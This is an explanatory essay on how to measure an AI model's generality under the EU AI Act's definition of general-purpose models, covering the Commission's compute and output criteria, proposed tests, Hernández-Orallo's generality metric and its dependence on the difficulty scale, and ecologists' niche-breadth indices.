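# Measuring how general an AI system is, for use in regulatory thresholds

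## What EU law means by a general-purpose AI model

Generality is how wide a range of tasks an AI system can do, while capability is how difficult those tasks can be. A chess engine that beats every human player has high capability in one game and almost no generality. A large language model, such as those behind chatbots, can translate a letter, explain a tax form and write a short program, though it does some of these things well and others badly. The distinction matters in law because the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for "general-purpose AI models". The Act defines these models in words but gives no procedure for telling whether a given model is one. Ecologists face a comparable problem in sorting species into generalists and specialists, and have measured the breadth of species' niches for decades. To judge whether they could measure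 an AI model's breadth well enough to base legal duties on it, regulators first need to establish what the Act's definition requires them to measure.

### Which models bring which duties

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies only to models that meet the definition, though other chapters may still cover products that use a model outside it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company releasing a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for these models), inform the developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they still need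 the copyright policy and the summary.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the computation used). Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Only general-purpose models can be classed as having systemic risk, so a specialised model is subject to neither these duties nor the ones that apply to all general-purpose models, however much computation its training used.

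The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

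A model kept in-house can still fall under the AI Act. The relevant passage is recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles and guide their interpretation but are not themselves binding. According to the summary in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a provider that builds a model into its own product has also placed the model on the market. Purely internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights and does not involve a model with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is exempt. Recital 97 also recognises that an existing model can be modified into a new one. The Commission treats the modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third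 of the original model's training compute.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(63) defines a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications, regardless of how it reaches the market. Such models are typically trained on large amounts of data with self-supervision, where a model learns by predicting parts of its data without human labels, but the definition doesn't require this. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

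The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In Article 3, the regulation only revises the definition of "safety component" and adds definitions of smaller companies (Council of the EU, 2026). Point 63 is unchanged in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Nearly every phrase in the definition requires a number. To see where the numbers go, suppose an examiner gives five tasks to three models and scores the results from 0 to 100. The scores here are invented.

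| Task | Large language model | Small language model | Speech transcriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | 88 | 61 | 0 |
| Translate a letter | 91 | 58 | 0 |
| Solve a school algebra problem | 84 | 52 | 0 |
| Write a short program | 79 | 47 | 0 |
| Transcribe a phone call | 72 | 0 | 97 |

The five rows make up the task battery, the set of tasks on which the examiner tests a system. Each column is a capability profile, the list of one system's uncombined scores. The examiner also needs a pass mark, the score at which a system counts as competent at a task. With a pass mark of 60, the large language model passes all five tasks, and the small model and the transcriber pass one each. Task coverage is the share of the battery, by weight, on which a system reaches the pass mark. If all tasks have equal weight, coverage is 100 percent for the large language model and 20 percent for each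 of the other two. A regulator then needs a cut-off, the value of the measure at which a legal duty begins. At a cut-off of 60 percent, the duty applies only to the large language model.

The rows are the "distinct tasks", but the Act has no rule for telling where one task stops and the next begins. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, looked for existing task lists and found that they varied widely in detail. O*NET, a database of occupations, has one list of about 19,500 task statements and a coarser one of some 300 work activities. The longer list has separate entries for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, though most people would call them the same job. The level of detail can change whether a system passes. Suppose the examiner replaces the single transcription row with ten, one per language, and the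 transcriber passes them all. It now passes 10 tasks out of 14, or 71 percent, and clears the cut-off even though its abilities haven't changed.

The Act requires a general-purpose model to perform tasks "competently", which implies a pass mark for each task. Lowering that mark from 60 to 45 raises the number of tasks the small language model passes from one out of five to four, but doesn't change the results for the other two models. A pass mark is necessary because almost any text generator can attempt almost any written task. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a crude autocomplete program, which could in theory finish a complex report but would do it badly. The Act doesn't specify a score or a standard of comparison, so "competently" could mean better than guessing, as well as a trained person, or something in between.

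One could judge whether a model's range of tasks is "wide" by counting the tasks it passes, calculating their share of some list, or assessing how different they are from one another. These measures can rank models differently. A model that passes forty kinds of text-editing task has a higher count than one that passes ten tasks in medicine, law, music and programming, but the second model is arguably broader.

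The Act's definition also refers to "significant generality". The word "significant" implies a scale with a cut-off, but the Act provides neither. It is also unclear whether the phrase is a separate condition. It may only restate "a wide range of distinct tasks", in which case one measure will do for both. But if it means something more, such as the ability to take on tasks that nobody has tested, past results alone cannot show whether a model meets it. The last condition, suitability for many downstream systems, does little to separate general models from narrow ones, since a transcription model can also be built into phones, hearing aids and courtroom software.

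Autonomy and reach can both be mistaken for generality. Autonomy is how much a system does without human direction. A chess engine that plays whole tournaments unaided is highly autonomous but still specialised. Reach is measured by the number of users, and the Act treats it separately, as one of the criteria the Commission may use to designate a model as a systemic risk.

### Parameters, compute and type of output

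The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that the definition lists factors in a general manner, without specific criteria that a provider could apply. The Commission also judged it "not feasible" to list precisely the capabilities and tasks required, because these models vary so much. For now, providers have a set of proxies, all of which are easier to observe than breadth of competence.

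The oldest is in recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, "should be considered to display significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Recital 99 adds large generative models as a typical example, because they produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks. The European Commission concluded in its earlier question-and-answer page that a model that works in a single medium can qualify if the medium is flexible enough, and so can a model that its developer has tuned to excel at one task.

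In July 2025 the Commission turned the recitals into a criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The compute figure is a translation of the billion parameters. For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words in the training data. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens.

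Neither parameter count nor training compute measures what a model can do, and the translation between them is loose, as the European Commission's own annex shows. The annex lists eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so it should be general-purpose under recital 98 but falls below the compute threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, too few for the recital, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens and exceeds the compute threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

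The April 2025 consultation draft set the compute threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, and made it a presumption that a provider could rebut, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. A footnote in the final text explains that several of the draft's reference models fell below 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided that they were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The Commission raised the threshold because it had changed the sample of models, without any new finding about how compute relates to breadth. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but defends it as a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

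The condition on output has more to do with generality than the condition on compute does. The European Commission argues that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other medium confers such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators typically do less, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content on request. The output condition is a sensible first filter because it would exclude a chess program or a weather model that took 10^24 FLOP to train, which the compute condition alone would include.

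### The exceptions

The criterion is only indicative. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks significant generality or cannot perform a wide range of tasks competently, and a model that has those qualities is general-purpose even if it misses the criterion. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP. The model meets the criterion because it generates text and its compute is ten times the threshold, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently.

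Most of the guidelines' examples are exceptions of this kind. The Commission describes nine models that are out of scope, and by its own reading six of them meet the criterion: the transcriber, a speech synthesiser, an image upscaler, a tool for filling in damaged pictures, a music generator and a sound-effects generator. (The two picture tools are included because they "can generate images", although the criterion itself covers only images made from text.) The Commission excludes all six because it judges that each performs a narrow set of tasks. The criterion therefore does not settle whether a specialised model large enough to meet it is general-purpose. The provider still has to apply Article 3(63), which requires knowing how many tasks make up a narrow set and how well a model must perform a task for it to count.

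The sound-effects generator can produce speech, but the speech is too poor to stay consistent over a brief conversation, so the Commission gives it no credit. In effect, the Commission applies a minimum standard of quality without measuring it. The transcriber example depends just as much on an unstated choice about which tasks to count separately. Treating transcription as one narrow task is reasonable, but a provider with a less obvious case, such as a model for legal work that drafts, translates, searches and summarises, has no rule for deciding how many tasks to count.

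The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on its own reading and promises to assess each case individually. The European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has the text of 18 July 2025, and no revision had appeared by early December 2026.

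### Earlier proposals to measure generality directly

Before the Act was finalized, several people proposed testing for generality itself. The draft that the Council of the EU adopted in December 2022 instead relied on the provider's intention, covering systems meant to perform "generally applicable functions" such as image recognition, translation or pattern detection. Uuk and colleagues thought this wording was broad enough to cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They also cite a survey of European start-ups in which 45 percent said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and another 13 percent could not tell.

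The most ambitious proposal came from Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, in April 2022. Uuk and colleagues reproduce both of his definitions. Under the one he preferred, a general-purpose system is one that scores above x percent on an official EU test suite for generality, run by a "European Benchmarking Institute". Under the other, a stopgap, a system would qualify if one could reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of tasks from an official EU list, for example ten or more, without substantial modification. The preferred definition includes the fixed set of tests and the cut-off that a definition needs, and names a body to maintain them. But Moës left the value of x open, and an overall percentage doesn't settle how to weigh breadth against performance, because a model can reach 50 percent by being mediocre at everything or by being perfect at half the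 tasks.

Uuk and colleagues compared four approaches, judging each on whether it was practical, flexible enough for different kinds of AI, and likely to last. The first, quantity, counts the distinct tasks a system could perform. It is the simplest, but someone has to keep the list of tasks current and free of overlaps, and a count ignores how well the system does them. The second, performance, also requires the system to do the tasks well. It is difficult to agree on what counts as satisfactory and to choose benchmarks (standardised tests with published scores), since many existing ones go unused or measure their target misleadingly.

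Their third approach is adaptability, or how easily a system takes on a task it could not do before, whether from a few examples in its instructions or through further training. Testing adaptability can reveal generality that a fixed table misses. For example, the game *AI Dungeon* used the language model GPT-3 only for fantasy role-playing, yet players found prompts that gave them the rest of GPT-3's abilities. However, some systems without a fixed purpose do not adapt in this way, so a regulator relying on adaptability alone would miss them. The fourth approach is emergence, which refers to abilities that appear as developers scale a model up and that nobody trained for specifically. Emergence is good evidence of generality when evaluators observe it, but its absence proves little, because they often cannot predict it and most known cases in 2023 were in language models.

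Uuk and colleagues recommended treating a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any of the four. They worried that developers might deliberately fall short on the number of tasks or on test scores to escape scrutiny, and this rule would make that hard because a developer would have to stay under every threshold. But the thresholds were all still to be set, and since passing any one would be enough, a single badly chosen threshold would include narrow systems. Compute is at least hard to fake in this way, because a developer cannot lower it by having the model answer badly.

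The legislators adopted none of these tests. In its 2025 draft guidelines, the AI Office found benchmarks useful in some cases but "too immature" to classify models reliably, as Mason Hayes & Curran report. The final guidelines are a little more open. In a footnote, the European Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future, and it commits to keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply relatively easily. Technical standards might also provide an agreed test, but the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

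## Generality and capability as two separate quantities

An overall test score, such as the one Moës proposed as a legal criterion, mixes generality with capability. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues showed how to calculate the two separately using results from only one system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre is among the institutions behind the paper. The method also requires a measure of each task's difficulty, which test scores don't supply.

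### What an average leaves out

The paper illustrates the problem with two invented agents (an agent here is any person, animal or program that takes a test). Each attempts six tasks of four pass-or-fail items and gets 15 of the 24 items right, an average of 0.625. The first agent solves two or three of the four items in every task. The second solves 15 of the 16 items in four tasks and none in the other two.

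Variance, which measures how far an agent's scores spread around its average, can mislead when used to compare the two agents' breadth. It is 0.016 for the first agent and 0.203 for the second, which makes the first look far more general. But when the items are sorted by difficulty, the second looks more general, because it solves the easy items and fails the hard ones, while the first fails items at every level, including every item from one of the test's four subject areas. The first agent's low variance hid that gap because the items from that area were in different tasks.

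*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) identifies other faults in variance as a measure of generality. An agent that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has a higher variance than one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, though the pattern is the same with every score doubled. On pass-or-fail items, the variance equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of items solved, so it adds no information to the average. An agent that fails every item has zero variance, so it would count as completely general.

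The average depends on how many easy and hard items the test contains. If two models do equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones, a benchmark of mostly easy questions will give them similar scores. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of the items in 25 popular benchmarks and compares each benchmark with an even spread from easiest to hardest. In 10 of them, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread.

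Averaging also lets strong domains make up for weak ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by combining a series of averages that penalize weak scores more and more heavily. If a model scores 90 in three domains and 10 in a fourth, its ordinary average is 70, but its harmonic mean, at the severe end of the series, is 30. This method summarizes an uneven model more fairly, but it still produces a single number, which a model can raise either by closing gaps or by improving everywhere.

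### Why the g factor describes a population

Psychologists have a much older candidate measure of general ability, the g factor. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this pattern by a single hidden variable, g, that accounts for much of the difference between people's scores. One might hope to calculate g for AI models and use it to measure their generality.

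g summarises the correlations between tests across a group of test-takers, and it changes with the group. Hernández-Orallo recounts that Spearman split one set of people by ability and found that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal one. Psychologists still dispute why. The strength of g in a group doesn't measure how broad any one member's abilities are, and a group with a very strong g can still contain a few extreme specialists.

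A pattern between people also doesn't have to hold within one person. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives height and weight as an example where the two patterns agree. Taller people are usually heavier, and a growing child gains height and weight together. In other cases the patterns differ, and the only way to find out is to study individuals over time. According to *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, almost none of the evidence for g comes from such studies.

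Unlike people, AI systems have no natural population to sample. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that anyone could add many copies of an unusual program, good only at one narrow set of hard problems, and shift the statistics until all the other programs looked unusual. A model's status under a legal test that used g would therefore depend on which other models were in the comparison. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns against merely replacing mean performance with g. The *ADELE technical blog* recommends choosing a set of basic capabilities in advance instead of extracting them from a population.

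### The metric, step by step

The 2021 metric gives every test item a difficulty, h. This can come from the item itself, such as the size of a maze or the amount of distortion in a picture, or from how other agents performed on it. The next step is to plot ψ(h), the share of items of difficulty h that the agent solves. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), for instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna solves 96 percent of the easy planning problems and 69 percent of the hard ones.

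Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Since ψ is a proportion, Ψ has the same unit as difficulty. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above it has a capability of 5. Unlike an average over items, the area weights equal ranges of difficulty equally, however many items each contains.

Generality depends on where along the scale the successes lie. The metric first multiplies each success by its difficulty and adds up the results, which gives the moment:

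M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. For an agent with a clean limit, who solves everything below it and nothing above, that average is exactly half of Ψ. Any other agent with the same capability has missed some easier items and solved some harder ones instead, so its average is higher. The gap between twice the average and Ψ is therefore zero for the clean limit and positive for everyone else. Multiplying the gap by Ψ and taking the square root gives the spread:

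S = √((2M/Ψ − Ψ) × Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality, Γ, is 1/S. The table shows four agents on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, all with a capability of 5. The last column gives normalised generality.

| Agent | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Success falls steadily from 100% at 0 to none at 10 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 | +0.82 |
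| Solves half the items at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything above | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

If the test has equally many items at each difficulty, all four get the same average score of 50 percent.

Spread is easier to understand as a kind of standard deviation. Suppose that in each domain, such as translation or algebra, an agent succeeds up to some difficulty and fails at anything harder. Then Ψ is the average of these limits and S is their standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove the link to standard deviation for success curves shaped like a normal distribution, and the same algebra works for any curve that never rises with difficulty. An agent is therefore perfectly general if it starts to fail at the same difficulty in every domain. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of generality, because it measures how similar the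 agent's limits are across the tested domains and not how many domains there are.

The normalised version makes it possible to compare tests with different difficulty scales. If the scale runs from 0 to q, an agent that succeeds equally often at every difficulty has S² = Ψ(q − Ψ), and the least general agent possible has twice that. Normalised generality, γ, places an agent between these landmarks, and after some simplification its size is

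√|1 − S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ))|

with a plus sign if S² is below Ψ(q − Ψ) and a minus sign if it is above. (The formula as printed in the paper puts a negative number under the root for every agent on the general side, so the sign has to go outside to give the stated range of −1 to +1.) The root makes weak patterns look stronger than they are. An agent whose success slips only from 60 percent on the easiest items to 40 percent on the hardest already scores 0.37.

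An agent with a high generality score is predictable. If a perfectly general agent solves one task, it also solves every easier one. Of two such agents, the more capable can do everything the other can. Users of current models often can't count on this. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are very good on average but still hard to use productively, because their reliability varies from task to task in ways that users can't foresee.

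### Tests on people, animals and programs

The first test used Elithorn's mazes, a puzzle in which players look for the route through a lattice that collects the most yellow dots. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people and estimated difficulty from features such as the maze's size and the density of dots. Mean normalised generality was 0.31. About 13 percent of the players scored below zero, which means they did worse on the easier mazes, perhaps because they relied on a strategy that suited only some layouts. Generality was almost unrelated to capability, with a correlation of 0.03. No single factor explained more than about 12 percent of the variation, so factor analysis would have found no dominant g, even though some players were very general by the new measure.

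In a second test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. The difficulty of each series was measured with Levin's Kt, a theoretical quantity that combines the length of a program that can produce the series with the time it takes to run. The people had a mean generality of 0.45, and more capable people tended to be more general (a correlation of 0.36). Including the programs lowers the mean to 0.41 and the correlation to 0.32. Two programs that only look for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most people, because they solved some hard series of that type and failed simple series of other types. An average score would not have shown this specialisation.

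The paper's most striking number, a correlation of 0.92 between generality and capability, is also its least reliable. It comes from an object recognition task in which humans, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. The data covered only a small range of difficulties and consisted of group results, one from 1,472 people and another from five monkeys. The paper acknowledges that this design may itself have produced the correlation. An agent that does well over a small range solves almost everything in it, so its curve of success against difficulty has to drop steeply at the end, and the metric counts a steep drop as generality.

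Across all the tests, the paper finds little sign that generality falls as capability rises. Spearman's split groups had suggested that it might. The correlations are mostly close to zero, which supports treating the two as separate quantities. However, the tests are small and self-contained, and none involves a system with nearly the range of a current language model.

### Dependence on the difficulty scale

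In another experiment, ten rats had to pick out a new smell from among those they had met before, up to 72 of them. The difficulty was the number of smells to remember. Mean generality was only 0.28, since most rats did almost as well with many smells as with few. Each rat may have remembered some smells and not others. Or the number of smells may not be what makes the task hard, and the researchers who ran the original experiment had already suspected that it doesn't tax working memory in the way people assumed. The metric cannot distinguish between these explanations. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a group's mean generality as an indication of how much of its behaviour the difficulty measure explains.

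They also applied the metric to 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements. They measured each flower's difficulty first by how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the data belonged to another species, and then by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify it. With the first scale, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a type of decision tree. With the second, the most capable was a linear discriminant and the most general was a support vector machine, two other standard methods. The correlation between generality and capability changed from −0.32 to 0.11, although both scales were reasonable and the programs' answers were identical in both analyses.

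How hard people find a task is a poor measure of how hard language models find it, although it is the obvious scale to use. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets to estimate difficulty with item response theory. Test designers use this method for school exams to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. The researchers then compared their estimates with school grade, expert ratings, answer length and other human-based indicators. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one set of maths problems. Answer length had a negative correlation in several other datasets, and most indicators had correlations close to zero.

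Some of the mismatches are extreme. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models on word puzzles. More than 80 percent of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed them over 92 percent of the time. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that the models it tested could solve well-known logic puzzles but tended to fail trivial versions of them, partly because they had memorised the originals. Newer models may well no longer have these faults. On a human scale of difficulty, such errors lower a model's generality more than failures on hard tasks do, which is appropriate if the user expects human-like reliability.

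The evidence for the human scale is stronger in mathematics. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that difficulty estimates derived from models mostly rise with the human-assigned levels of a standard set of 500 problems, with exceptions such as the easiest geometry questions. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between the human-rated difficulty of maths problems and models' accuracy. Human-rated difficulty and difficulty for models are clearly related, but a regulator could not use one in place of the other.

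Estimating difficulty from the models' own results fits better. Kordi and colleagues checked their scale on a family of newer models not used to build it, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. But estimating difficulty this way makes the measure depend on a population again, which is the problem that made g unsuitable. A model that fails where most others succeed will look specialised, whatever its range. The choice of models also matters. *RIDE* found that difficulty estimates from 11 models of a single family matched neither overall accuracy nor human ratings. The 2021 paper offers a partial remedy, which is to estimate difficulties once from a reference group and apply them unchanged to each new agent. That would at least stop a model's score from changing whenever a competitor released a new model.

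A fixed scale assumes that the same tasks are hard for every system, but the best current models differ in which tasks they do badly on. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 software engineering tasks. The scores of the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. On 14 tasks they were at least 40 points apart, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. *You Know What I Mean* (2026), which tests whether models can find the software records that people refer to in conversation, also found no single order of difficulty. A scale that exactly matched either Claude's or GPT-6 Astra's failures would give that model perfect generality and the other a lower score.

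The same problems can be hard in one respect and easy in another. In *BANGLAPLAN*, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, without its extended reasoning mode, scored 37 percent on easy problems and 7 percent on hard ones when it had to produce a plan. When it had to recognise that a problem had no solution, it scored 54 percent on easy problems and 67 percent on hard ones. A regulator using the benchmark's difficulty levels would find the model general at planning and the opposite of general at recognising unsolvable problems.

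Ranking the tasks correctly would not be enough either, because the metric also uses the distances between them. Suppose difficulty is the time a skilled person needs for a task. One model can do tasks of up to 2 hours in half its domains and up to 8 hours in the rest. For a second model, these limits are 16 and 24 hours. The spreads are 3 and 4, so the first model is more general. Now suppose the examiner measures difficulty in doublings of time. This scale keeps the tasks in the same order and is just as defensible, since the step from one hour to two seems larger than the step from 23 to 24. The limits become 1 and 3 for the first model and 4 and about 4.6 for the second. The spreads are now 1 and 0.3, so the second model is more general.

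### A system that does only easy things

An assistant that could do every task up to difficulty 2, in any domain, and nothing harder would have a capability of 2, a moment of 2 and a spread of √(4 − 4) = 0, so its generality would be infinite. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) used an earlier version of the metric and got the same result for two agents, one with a perfect record up to difficulty 5 and the other up to difficulty 2. It stressed that only capability could tell them apart.

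Hernández-Orallo and colleagues intended this. They ask whether a system could be general without being very intelligent, such as an assistant that can only do a wide range of simple things, and they say that the large language models of 2021 were reasonably good at such a range. A strength of their approach is that it distinguishes a broad system from a specialist of equal capability without any list of domains. If transcription makes up a fifth of the tasks at every difficulty, and the speech transcriber from the table of invented scores can do all of it, the transcriber has a capability of 2, the same as the simple assistant, but a spread of 4 and a normalised generality of 0.

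It does so only because the battery includes other domains at every level of difficulty. If the examiner tested the transcriber only on transcription, or if all the tasks up to difficulty 2 were transcription, it would also get a perfect score. A chess engine would likewise look perfectly general on a test of only chess problems.

A more awkward consequence for a legal test is that improving a model can lower its generality. Suppose a model reaches difficulty 5 in each of five equally weighted domains, so its spread is 0. If its developer then raises it to 10 in one domain, the model can still do everything it could before, but its spread rises to 2 and its generality falls from infinite to 0.5. If a legal duty depended on generality alone, a developer could escape it by improving the model in a single domain. A system that solves nothing also has a spread of 0.

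These results follow from separating generality from capability, and they don't justify merging the two again. But the Act requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks "competently", which involves both. A regulator using this metric would also need to set a minimum capability, and would have to accept that a more capable model can be less general.

### Later work on language models

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that developers should evaluate language models for generality instead of intelligence, and they take up the 2021 metric for the purpose. They do not calculate it for any model. They also give two definitions of generality that don't agree. The first is simply expected performance over all tasks, an average, though they go on to argue that an average cannot distinguish a model that fails trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest.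 The second is 1/S, but with a different formula for spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the model's successes. This measures how tightly the successes cluster around their own average, wherever that average is. On the scale from 0 to 10, a model that solves only the easiest fifth of the range gets a spread of 0.82, and so does a model that solves only the hardest fifth. The original formula gives the first model a spread of 0 and the second 5.7. Dhar and colleagues describe a small spread as a sign of success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline, but their formula doesn't require either.

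Other work separates breadth from performance without using this metric. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades performance in levels but recognises only two degrees of breadth, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised that division and proposed five levels of generality, the highest for systems that can perform the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Such levels are easy to explain, but assigning a system to one takes judgement. *Your Prompt Is My Command* (Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2024) discusses "human-centred generality" for models that people direct through prompts, which depends partly on how much effort the user must spend to get a task done.

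Hernández-Orallo has since applied his approach to the legal category of general-purpose AI, including in a 2024 talk at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, *Caveats and Solutions for Characterising General-Purpose AI*. In this later work he argues that phrases such as "a wide range of distinct tasks" remain vague without sound definitions of both capability and generality. He proposes first measuring a system's capability profile, using methods that go beyond total benchmark scores, and then deriving generality from that profile. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* takes the same two steps for the AI Act, but uses published scales of task demands instead of a single difficulty scale.

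## How ecologists measure niche breadth

To measure how specialised a species is, ecologists also start from a profile of how much it uses each kind of food or habitat. They reduce this profile to a single number, the species' niche breadth. The number matters because generalists and specialists seem to fare differently. *Defining and measuring ecological specialization* (Devictor, Clavel and colleagues, 2010) cites evidence that specialist species are declining and run a higher risk of extinction. A broad niche may also help a species invade new regions, though the evidence is mixed. *Habitat niche breadth predicts invasiveness in solitary ascidians* (Granot, Shenkar and Belmaker, 2017) lists three earlier studies in which a broad diet predicted invasion and three in which it didn't.

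Ecologists have proposed many indices of niche breadth since the late 1960s. The choice of index matters because two indices can rank the same animals in opposite orders.

### The resource matrix

Most of the indices start from the same table, which Colwell and Futuyma (1971), in *On the Measurement of Niche Breadth and Overlap*, called the resource matrix. Each row is a species, and each column is a resource state, meaning one category of food, habitat or condition, such as "termites" or "sunny and dry". Each cell holds the number of individuals of that species that the ecologist found in or using that state. Dividing a cell by its row total gives p, the share of the species' use that goes to that state, so the values of p in a row add up to 1. The indices don't correct for the choice of categories, which can make a specialist such as the koala look like a generalist.

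Calculating p correctly takes some care. *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* (2021), a chapter of Charles Krebs's handbook of ecological methods, gives the example of two foxes, one of which has eaten a single hare and the other 99 mice. Pooling all the prey makes hares 1 percent of the foxes' diet. The chapter averages over the foxes, which makes hares 50 percent, because the independent samples are the foxes, not the individual prey. Pooling therefore makes the species appear to live almost entirely on mice, while averaging makes it appear to eat the two foods equally.

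Neither calculation shows that each fox ate only one kind of prey. Devictor and colleagues point out that many species that look like generalists are collections of specialised individuals. Roughgarden's 1972 method accounts for this by splitting a population's total breadth into the variety within individual diets and the differences between individuals. For these two foxes, all the breadth comes from the differences between them.

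### Evenness and plain counts

In 1968 Richard Levins proposed measuring breadth by how evenly a species spreads itself over the resource states:

B = 1 / Σp²

The sum Σp² is the chance that two items drawn at random from the diet belong to the same category. If a species eats only one food, the sum is 1 and B is 1. If it eats n foods in equal amounts, the sum is 1/n and B is n. A value in between can be read as a number of equally used foods, so a species with a B of 4 has a diet as concentrated as one made up of four equal parts. To compare studies with different numbers of categories, ecologists usually rescale the index to run from 0 to 1:

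B_A = (B − 1) / (n − 1)

Levins also suggested a formula from information theory, the Shannon index:

H′ = −Σ p ln p

The Shannon index, H′, measures how uncertain we would be about which food a species will eat next. It is 0 for a species that eats only one food and ln n for a species that eats all n foods equally. Dividing H′ by ln n therefore gives a scale from 0 to 1, known as Shannon evenness or J′.

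Both formulas measure only evenness. Doubling every count in a row leaves the shares unchanged, so the indices stay the same. Colwell and Futuyma note that B is closely related to the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a row with n categories, B = n / (1 + CV²), so the niche is narrower when the counts vary more relative to their mean.

The simplest alternative is to count the resource states that each make up more than some minimum share of a species' use. *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* suggests 5 percent as a reasonable minimum for many species but calls the choice "completely arbitrary". A minimum above 10 percent keeps the count below ten, because the shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent. When resources are finely divided into categories, the chapter recommends a lower minimum, roughly one divided by the number of categories.

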